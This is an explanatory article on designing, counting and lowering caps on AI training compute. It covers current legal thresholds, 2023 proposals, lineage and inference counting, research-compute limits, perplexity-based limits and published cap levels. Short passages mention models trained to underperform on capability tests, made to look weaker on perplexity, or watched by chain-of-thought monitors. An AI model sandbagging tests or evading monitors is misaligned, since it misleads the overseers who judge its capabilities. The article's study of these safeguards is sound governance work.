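# Caps on AI training compute that move over time: setting them, enforcing them and exempting safety-focused developers

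## What a training-compute cap is and why it would have to move

A training-compute cap is a rule that forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated number of computing operations. As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have one in force. The idea entered public debate in 2023 through people who expect AI systems to become dangerous before anyone knows how to control them. A cap is meant to hold back the most capable models while safety research and governments catch up. The cap would have to change over the years. A model that takes a huge computer to train this year will take a smaller one later, so a fixed cap would restrain less and less.

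### Counting operations

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by repeatedly showing it data and adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

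FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed rather than the total amount of compute used. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the speedometer reading. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, or a thousand A100s running for a year or ten thousand for a little over five weeks. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

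A limit stated in FLOP is meant to be a bright line, a numerical rule that lets anyone tell whether a developer has complied without using judgement. But when Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard method for measuring training compute. They thought the details mattered little because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, which would soon outweigh small differences in accounting. This is reasonable for a threshold that developers are expected to pass as they scale up. Under a cap, however, developers would have a strong incentive to train just below the limit, where small accounting differences could determine whether they had complied.

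The concern behind a training-compute cap is what a model can do, and compute serves as a stand-in for that. The link comes from scaling laws, the relationships researchers have measured between the compute that goes into a model and its loss, which is the amount of error in its predictions. As compute rises together with the quantity of data and the number of parameters, loss falls fairly smoothly and predictably.

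Abilities that matter in practice improve less smoothly as compute grows. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model: early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, in which a nearly correct sum counts as a failure. The article replies that people often care about all-or-nothing measures, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Either way, a cap is awkward to design, because a developer can predict how many operations a training run will take more confidently than what the finished model will be able to do.

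The main reason to cap compute rather than test directly for dangerous abilities is that regulators can work out compute before training starts, from the number of chips and the planned length of the run, whereas they can't test a model until it exists. Compute also depends on specialised hardware, which outsiders can see. Heim and Koessler point out that a company renting out chips could confirm how much compute a customer used without learning anything about the customer's methods. And because compute costs money, a high cap doesn't affect universities and small firms.

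Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, because some models with very high training compute may pose little danger and some with low compute may be very dangerous.

### Caps and triggers

Several laws already set thresholds in FLOP above which a developer takes on duties such as reporting or testing. These thresholds are not caps, because training above them remains legal.

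The European Union's AI Act has the lowest of these thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. That figure remains in the text consolidated to 27 July 2026, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page. According to Heim and Koessler, the provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can also contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. A cap that allowed the same challenge would not depend on compute alone.

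California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The state set it in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers above the threshold with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

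New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 definition almost word for word. Its amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It also requires a transparency report with each new frontier model and a report of any critical safety incident within 72 hours. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

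President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold anywhere, requiring developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on entering office. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which was more demanding than the state's later law, SB 53, but the governor vetoed it.

A company could train a model with 10^27 FLOP under any of these laws if it did the testing and paperwork, but a cap of 10^26 FLOP would prohibit the same run regardless of testing.

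The difference between triggers and caps also affects how to read the evidence, because the best-known defence of compute thresholds is a defence of triggers. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is a good first filter, an easy way to find the models that deserve a closer look, but that it should generally not determine on its own what a developer must do about the risk. A trigger that catches a harmless model wastes some weeks on an evaluation, whereas a cap stops the model from being built. Heim and Koessler do allow for precautionary measures tied to compute, so long as regulators can lift them when they turn out to be unnecessary. Supporters of a cap would say that this is roughly what they want. They argue that nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and that if a mistake could be fatal, a crude number with a wide safety margin is a sensible place to start. How persuasive this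 is depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks a fatal mistake is, and the merits of compute as a measure can't settle that.

### Why a fixed number weakens

Suppose a government adopted a cap of 10^25 FLOP from 1 January 2027. No one has proposed exactly this rule, but it will serve as the worked example from here on.

The first trend that weakens a fixed cap is algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Researchers find better architectures and training methods, and ways to learn more from the same data. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and these improvements halve the compute a particular model needs. A developer within the cap can now build what would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP when the cap began. After another halving, the figure is 4 × 10^25. The unchanged cap now permits models it was written to prevent. To keep the most capable legal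 model at the same level, the government would have to lower the cap by the same factor. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that algorithmic gains are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, though such estimates are hard to make and the pace of any moving cap depends on them.

As hardware price-performance (the number of operations that a dollar of hardware buys) improves, more developers can afford to train up to the cap. This doesn't raise the capability that a developer can reach under the cap, because the cap limits operations, not spending. A run of 10^25 FLOP that only well-funded companies can pay for at the start becomes affordable for smaller firms, and eventually for groups that inspectors don't know about. Secretly exceeding the cap also gets cheaper. Lowering the cap can offset better algorithms more or less exactly,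 but it is a much clumsier remedy for cheap hardware, which is mainly an enforcement problem.

It isn't obvious which way a trigger threshold should move. Heim and Koessler count algorithmic efficiency as a reason to lower it, but they also list reasons to raise it. Experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless. And as compute gets cheaper, more small actors cross the threshold, which burdens them and stretches the regulator. This second reason does not carry over to a cap. A cap exists to prevent actors from crossing it, so the fact that more small actors could do so is hardly a reason to raise it.

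The existing laws do provide for changing their thresholds. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the European threshold when necessary, in light of developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, so that it reflects "the state of the art". California's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models at the frontier, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The European wording could justify raising or lowering the threshold, but a threshold that follows the frontier, as in California, will tend to rise as the largest training runs grow. If a legislature used the Californian clause for a cap, the cap would probably rise with the industry it was supposed to restrain.

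### Two designs from 2023

The idea of a training-compute cap that falls over time comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning that AI could exterminate humanity. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky (2023) replied in *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, published in TIME on 29 March, that six months was far too short, and called for an indefinite, worldwide shutdown of large training runs. His proposal included a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. He wrote that governments should "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms" (quoted in Futurism).

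He wanted no exceptions, including for governments and militaries. In a version of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he tentatively considered one, for systems trained solely on problems in biology and not on text from the internet, but said he would drop it immediately if it complicated matters. The passage on the ceiling gives no starting number or rate of descent. He also demanded that the large computing clusters be shut down and every graphics processor sold be tracked, so a ceiling alone is much less than he asked for.

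David A. Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, proposed a more detailed scheme with two thresholds. The AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* page lists it as a set of rules against a "lab leak" accident during training, in which a model does harm before its developer has finished making it.

- Above the lower line, the Frontier threshold, state or international inspectors must oversee the run while it happens. They test for dangerous capabilities at several points, with a fixed share of the run's compute set aside for the purpose, and they can pause it at any time. The developer can appeal.
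- Above the upper line, the Horizon threshold, a run is forbidden by default. A developer may proceed only if a supermajority of an international expert board finds the case for its safety mechanisms convincing and the representatives of all the participating states agree.

In the terms used above, the Frontier threshold is a trigger, though a very demanding one, and the Horizon threshold is a cap with an exemption.

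Dalrymple's lines also move in both directions. They rise slightly every day on a schedule fixed in advance, so that capability does not jump suddenly when a pause ends. When someone discovers a way to train models with less compute, the expert board can vote to lower the lines through a fast formal procedure. Whether the cap rises or falls overall depends on how often such discoveries come and how boldly the board responds. Yudkowsky's ceiling needs no daily increase because he did not intend to let the frontier advance, whereas Dalrymple planned for it to advance slowly under supervision.

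He was stricter than any current law about what to count. A run's total would include all the computation since September 2021 that went into its ancestors, meaning the base model that a developer fine-tunes and any models that generated some of its training data. The weight of each operation would also depend on the precision of its numbers. One multiplication in an 8-bit format would count as 1.0 standard FLOP, one in 4-bit as 0.7 and one in 16-bit as 1.2. He called these coefficients negotiable.

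### The position in December 2026

Asking to slow AI down has since become respectable inside the companies that build it. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. A cap on training compute could be one such tool, but the letter does not mention it. The four options that Lifland and colleagues proposed a week after the letter rely on other measures, such as a minimum share of compute that companies must devote to serving outside users.

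Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, joined in that September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he wrote that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training". A second essay, on 30 November, outlined federal legislation and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). One of its proposals comes close to a cap. InfoCom's Greek account, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), describes a power to block training when a model's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not kept up. Those limits depend on what the model can do, regardless of how many operations were used to train it.

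A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, not yet enacted, would ban superintelligent AI outright. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November even to a proposed safety cutoff of 10^25 FLOP, the European level, saying it would raise costs for smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives his estimate that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP. If he is right, the illustrative cap is a hundred times below current practice, and adopting it would require a steep cut in training compute before the cap had moved at all.

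The closest thing to a compute limit now in force is a US export rule from November 2026. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it requires a licence for supplying advanced chips that will give Chinese entities remote access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts this at about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips and notes that data centres inside the United States currently fall outside the rule. The threshold is based on how fast the hardware can run and doesn't limit the total computation it performs over time. At a rated speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second each, 760 H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP in about five months.

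## Choosing what the cap counts

A cap of 10^25 FLOP is ambiguous unless it specifies which operations count. Developers build a model in stages, reuse the output of older models, discard failed attempts and then use more computing power to run the finished model. Whether the cap counts any one of these can determine whether a model is legal. Instead of counting operations per model, some people would limit a company's research, its spending or its models' abilities.

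### A single training run

The narrowest unit is the FLOP of one run. Normally that means pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The total depends on the amount and type of data, the size and architecture of the model and the training method, as *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) explains. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, engineers have a standard estimate:

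training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The estimate leaves out some smaller calculations. For the many models that send each token through only part of the network, engineers count just the parameters in use.

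Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the illustrative cap. A regulator can check this figure against the hardware used. If each H100 runs at 40% of its rated 10^15 operations per second, the training run needs 10,000 of them for about 26 days.

The two methods can disagree even when everyone is honest. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed. If they repeat the whole prediction step, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token, and the run comes to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. There is a good case for leaving the repetition out of the count because it doesn't improve the model, but the run will look a fifth over the limit to an inspector who sees only chip usage.

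A cap that counts each training run separately covers the very large pre-training runs that its supporters worry about most, but does not cover any training that follows. A developer could stop just short of the cap, declare the model finished and continue training it under the name of fine-tuning.

### The whole lineage

Modern models get a lot of post-training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model generates 1.5 trillion tokens of attempts and then trains on all of them. The training adds 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the attempts takes two operations per parameter per token, which adds another 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

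The developer then makes a smaller successor by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The successor has 10 billion parameters and learns from 5 trillion tokens of synthetic data, all of it text that the large model wrote. Training it takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and producing the text took the large model 10^24. The totals against a cap of 10^25 look like this:

| What counts | Large model | Distilled successor |
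|---|---|---|
| First training run only | 9.0 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| All training of the model itself | 9.9 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| The above, plus writing the attempts or synthetic data | 1.02 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Everything, including ancestor models | 1.02 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^25 |

The large model stays within the cap only if the compute used to generate practice attempts doesn't count as training. The successor uses 3% of the allowance if only its own training counts, but it exceeds the cap if the compute used to train its parent model is included.

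In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, sets out a method for the last row. He starts from the "compute causal graph", which includes every computation that could have changed a model's output if its own result had been different. That covers data preparation, training and fine-tuning. If an input came from another AI model, the count also includes that model's training, unless a human has significantly changed the input. When in doubt, whoever is counting assumes that an earlier computation had an influence.

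Under this method, a fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used to train its base model, prepare the new data and do the fine-tuning. A distilled model's total includes the total for the larger model used to train it. Compute spent on trial models that a human looks at and discards doesn't count.

This closes the fine-tuning loophole, and it stops a developer from distilling abilities that took a lot of compute into a model whose own training took little. It also produces odd results. If the developer had skipped reinforcement learning, the large model would have been legal at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its weaker distilled successor, at 1.03 × 10^25, would not have been. A small firm that fine-tuned a legal model could push it over the cap with a trivial amount of extra training. A legislature could exempt small modifications, but it would then have to set a second threshold for what counts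 as small.

The causal graph is also hard to draw in practice. Much of the text on the web now comes from AI models, so a strict reading would add the training compute of every widely used chatbot to the total for any model trained on web text. A developer that buys data from a supplier may not know which models produced it. Dalrymple's scheme, which likewise counts a model's ancestors, goes back only to September 2021. A cutoff date is cruder than stopping at a significant human change, but an inspector can apply it without arguing about what "significant" means.

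Discarded trials leave a bigger gap. Before a large run, developers train many smaller models to find out what works, and Aguirre doesn't count these if a human chose among them. A developer could therefore use many times the capped amount of compute on experiments and apply everything it learned to one compliant model. On a literal reading, trials do count if an automated system chooses among them, which would matter more as companies hand their research over to AI.

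### Running the model

A cap on training compute doesn't count the compute used to run the finished model, however broadly it defines training. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they write more. With 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the 100-billion-parameter model uses about 10^16 FLOP on one answer. A billion such answers use 10^25 FLOP, as much as the cap allows for training. A developer that can't legally train a larger model can have the legal one generate more reasoning, run many copies in parallel or connect it to other software.

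In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan raise as a main objection to rules that look only at models that the abilities and risks of current systems come increasingly from the surrounding software and the compute used to run them. Regulators also lose some ability to anticipate progress. When progress came mostly from larger pre-training runs, they could track it through chips and energy, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes. Compute spread over millions of customer requests is harder to track and is a weaker guide to future progress.

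If a developer trains its next model on reasoning that the current one produced, a lineage count includes the compute used to produce that reasoning. To cover other inference compute, Aguirre adds a second limit, on speed. He defines the inference compute rate as the compute used to produce the next output divided by the time since the last one. For a model running steadily, this is about the speed of the cluster it runs on. His example combines a training limit with an inference limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, about the rated speed of 100,000 H100s.

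A government could also limit the speed of the hardware. Inspectors would count the chips and multiply by their rated speed, without needing to know anything about the models. This would catch both secret training and heavy reasoning. But a speed limit doesn't cap total compute, because a slower cluster can run for longer. For example, a cluster rated at 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly a thousand H100s, reaches 10^25 FLOP in 116 days of perfect use, and a cluster half the size reaches it in 232. A speed limit also treats a data centre that serves customers the same as one that trains a new model. Speed seems better suited to triggering oversight than to a ban. In Aguirre's scheme, chips in a fast-linked cluster would need regular permission from a remote overseer to keep computing once the cluster reaches 10^18 FLOP/s.

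### A company's research compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a unit designed to include the experiments that a per-model count misses. They would measure capabilities research compute, meaning all the compute a company spends on making its future models more capable. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training runs, and any internal use of AI that helps with these. Research that advances both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research.

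Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the type of chip, the hours used and the person or AI agent that started it. It would convert the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities and other work, and the company would publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. In one invented disclosure, 64% of the compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, and another 2% to serving customers in ways that also feed back into training. In a second invented disclosure, with pacing in force, 20% goes to capabilities research and 51% to serving customers.

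This count includes failed trials and the search for better algorithms, so capping it is the only option here that directly limits algorithmic progress. But the cap no longer has a clear boundary. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities work precisely. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't use its other compute in ways that greatly advance capabilities, but that condition is hard to meet, because an experiment that makes a model's reasoning easier to follow may also show how to train a better one. They also warn that jobs can end up in the wrong category, or on another company's chips, without anyone intending to deceive, so auditors would have to check how jobs are classified.

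Lifland and colleagues try to avoid the sorting by setting minimums for other uses. In their example, a company must use 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities. To stop companies from using the safety share for capabilities research, they would require them to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that cheated would pay for the work and share the benefit with its competitors. But safety researchers might avoid the company's best algorithms for fear of giving them away, and so study models less like the ones that matter. A friendly outside firm could also exploit the customer share by using the service to produce training data and selling it back, so Lifland and colleagues would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data.

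A designer must also choose whether to cap a share of a company's compute or a fixed amount. A company with 100,000 H100s that may spend 20% of its compute on capabilities research can use about 6 × 10^26 FLOP a year for it at rated speed, enough for about sixty runs of 10^25 FLOP each. If the company doubles its chips, the same 20% permits twice as much research, so in a growing industry the share would have to fall every year just to hold research compute steady. A fixed amount avoids this problem, but it would restrict the largest companies most and leave smaller ones free to catch up.

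### Money and company size

Critics of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, complained that its threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover ordinary models once compute got cheaper. An amendment therefore required covered models to cost at least $100 million as well, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recount.

A spending threshold suits a trigger, where the aim is to leave small developers alone, but it has the wrong effect in a cap. Better algorithms already get more from each operation, and when a dollar buys twice as many operations, a fixed spending limit also allows a run twice as large, so the cap loosens fastest when it most needs to tighten. Spending is also hard to measure for a company that owns its data centres, because the cost of a run depends on how its accountants spread the price of the chips over the years.

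Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to the company. Frontier models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and only five to ten firms in the United States make them. A law could cover any firm whose yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, passes a certain amount, much as American law already regulates banks and insurers whose products change quickly. Regulators could then examine everything the firm does, including matters unrelated to any one model, such as how it guards its algorithmic secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. A draft statute by Ball defines frontier research and development as any activity intended to develop or train advanced models. A company could not avoid a definition that broad by renaming a training run, though a court might have to decide what the company intended.

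This is a persuasive way to decide whom to supervise, but it does not supply a cap, because it leaves open what those developers may not build. A legislature can combine a test of the developer's size with a compute threshold, as Anthropic did in a June 2026 framework that sets duties for frontier developers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, those duties would fall on developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Applied to a cap, the same combination would let a small firm legally train above the compute threshold. Few small firms could afford to at first, but more could as hardware got cheaper.

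### Limiting capability instead

A cap in any of these units relies on compute, in some form, being a useful indicator of danger. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate anyone's ability to predict which abilities appear at which scale. She was writing about thresholds that trigger duties, but a cap depends even more on that relationship. Moving the cap answers part of her criticism, since a regulator can lower it as smaller models improve, but it doesn't help with abilities that nobody predicted.

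Amodei has come to a similar view of what a law should limit. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists pacing as the last of five principles for federal legislation. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he considers two ways to do it. The law could limit the computing power companies devote to expanding capabilities, or it could block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds before their safeguards have caught up. He favours the second. Diario TI reports that a specialised agency would choose the thresholds and that the essay gives no values for them.

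A capability threshold targets the abilities people fear, doesn't penalize a company for using inefficient but safer methods, and doesn't need adjusting when algorithms improve. It also links the decision to stop with a reason for starting again. But a rule against training a model above the threshold must rely on forecasts or on tests during the run, and companies could train a model to do badly in the tests. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this, for example by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and then retesting it. Developers also have no definite limit to follow until someone specifies the abilities and the scores.

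### Perplexity as a common measure

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other measurements. Such limits would fall between a cap on compute and a cap on capability.

To find a model's perplexity, a tester shows it text that it hasn't trained on and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is the log-perplexity:

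log-perplexity = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token. Raising e to the log-perplexity gives the perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both are better. Log-perplexity is the loss used in scaling laws.

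Pachocki published loss figures that OpenAI had kept private, measured on its internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. He writes that "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. He expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76, and would be about 50% between 0.68 and 0.70.

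Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, likewise want the first threshold to depend on how well people can monitor the models. Pachocki set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

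An advantage of capping perplexity is that the limit can stay the same when pre-training algorithms improve. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said in a personal capacity that perplexity seemed much better than compute alone because so much of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Developers can also watch the loss fall during a run and stop before reaching the limit, which is harder with a test of an ability such as hacking.

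The figures are not directly comparable between companies. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected on the day of the proposal that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so the score per token is lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative logarithms that add up to 1,170. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, the first scores 0.90 and the second scores 0.69, which appears to be well inside Pachocki's next window.

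Several OpenAI employees replied that they had made no specific proposal yet and that the correction was easy. They seem to be right about the arithmetic. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* adjusts scores to a common token count, which would put both models at 0.90. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring per byte of text, according to Mowshowitz. Microsoft had already tested its own MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's evaluation text and reported 0.819, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's scores because both companies split text the same way. Manheim's complaint was partly that a fair proposal shouldn't leave competitors to explain why it needs adjusting. The test text is harder to choose. It has to represent what matters and stay out of everyone's training data, since a model that has already seen the text will predict it far too well.

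Pachocki concedes a larger weakness, which is that reasoning at run time greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity at all. Mowshowitz notes that in the same figures GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have nearly the same score, so almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki also warns that nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller and smaller improvements in perplexity will accompany larger gains in ability, so the limits would have to move in ever smaller steps.

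Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Manheim's post, thought perplexity would be easy to game, since a developer could worsen a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that a more confident model scores better only if its accuracy rises to match, so a developer might make a capable model look weaker by making it overconfident. Manheim agreed that deliberately sabotaging a model's score on a known dataset would be trivial, but he thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to game. He also agreed that a limit on pre-training alone is insufficient.

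Stein-Perlman's other objection applies well beyond perplexity. If a rule limits only the models that companies build, their researchers will keep finding better algorithms that go unused. Once the rule ends, or a rival steals the algorithms, they can all be used at once to build a much more capable model. The illustrative cap has this gap because it allows any number of experiments below 10^25 FLOP. Capability thresholds have it too, although Amodei would add a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a much stronger new model couldn't help build its successors. Stein-Perlman therefore prefers Dean and Larsen's limit on research compute, though it requires someone to judge what each experiment was for. Designers who want a number that anybody can check are left with FLOP over the lineage, and they will have to keep lowering the cap.

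## Setting the first level

Published proposals for a cap on training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid new training runs of a size that developers had already completed dozens of times by 2025, while a cap of 10^27 FLOP would probably allow every run completed so far. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, so the choice of cap depends largely on how the designer handles that uncertainty.

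### The proposed levels

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify a compute threshold. It separates strict thresholds, which are caps, from regulated ones, above which a developer needs a licence or must accept monitoring.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest cap, 10^24 FLOP. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded. Artificial superintelligence means AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task. The treaty would also forbid more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models, and inspectors would monitor new runs of 10^22 FLOP or more.

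Aguirre's limit in *Keep the Future Human* is a thousand times higher, at 10^27. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and his colleagues chose the same limit in *A Narrow Path* (2025), and both proposals require licences from 10^25. *A Narrow Path* would cap hardware speed at 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre would cap it at 10^20.

Miotti's proposed cap rose a thousandfold between October 2023 and April 2025. *Taking Control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) recommended a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. Companies above some lower threshold would have had to show affirmative evidence of safety. Growth in the largest training runs explains only about a factor of eight of the increase, at the fourfold yearly rate that Heim and Koessler reported.

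The fourth proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), is harder to classify. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as setting a strict threshold of 10^25. It does call for a way to halt training above a critical level, but it mentions 10^25 only once, as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite for an initial ceiling that triggers higher scrutiny. Koopmanschap worked on both papers and may well know what the group intended, but in the published text the figure reads more like a trigger for scrutiny than a ban.

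| Proposal | Year | Cap (FLOP) | Oversight starts at (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 2023 | 10^24 | Below the cap, level not specified |
| Keep the Future Human (Aguirre) | 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) | 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2025 | 10^25, possibly only a trigger | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 2025 | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 |

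### What each level would stop

Scher and colleagues estimate the training compute of three models whose weights anyone can download: the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Commonly cited outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. There seems to be no comparable estimate for the leading closed models of 2026. The closest is Sacks's round figure of 10^27, which he gave while arguing against a threshold.

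| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Under a 10^24 cap | Under a 10^25 cap | Under a 10^27 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 times over | Legal | Legal |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 times over | Legal | Legal |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 5 times over | Legal | Legal |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 times over | 2 times over | Legal |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 times over | 50 times over | Legal |
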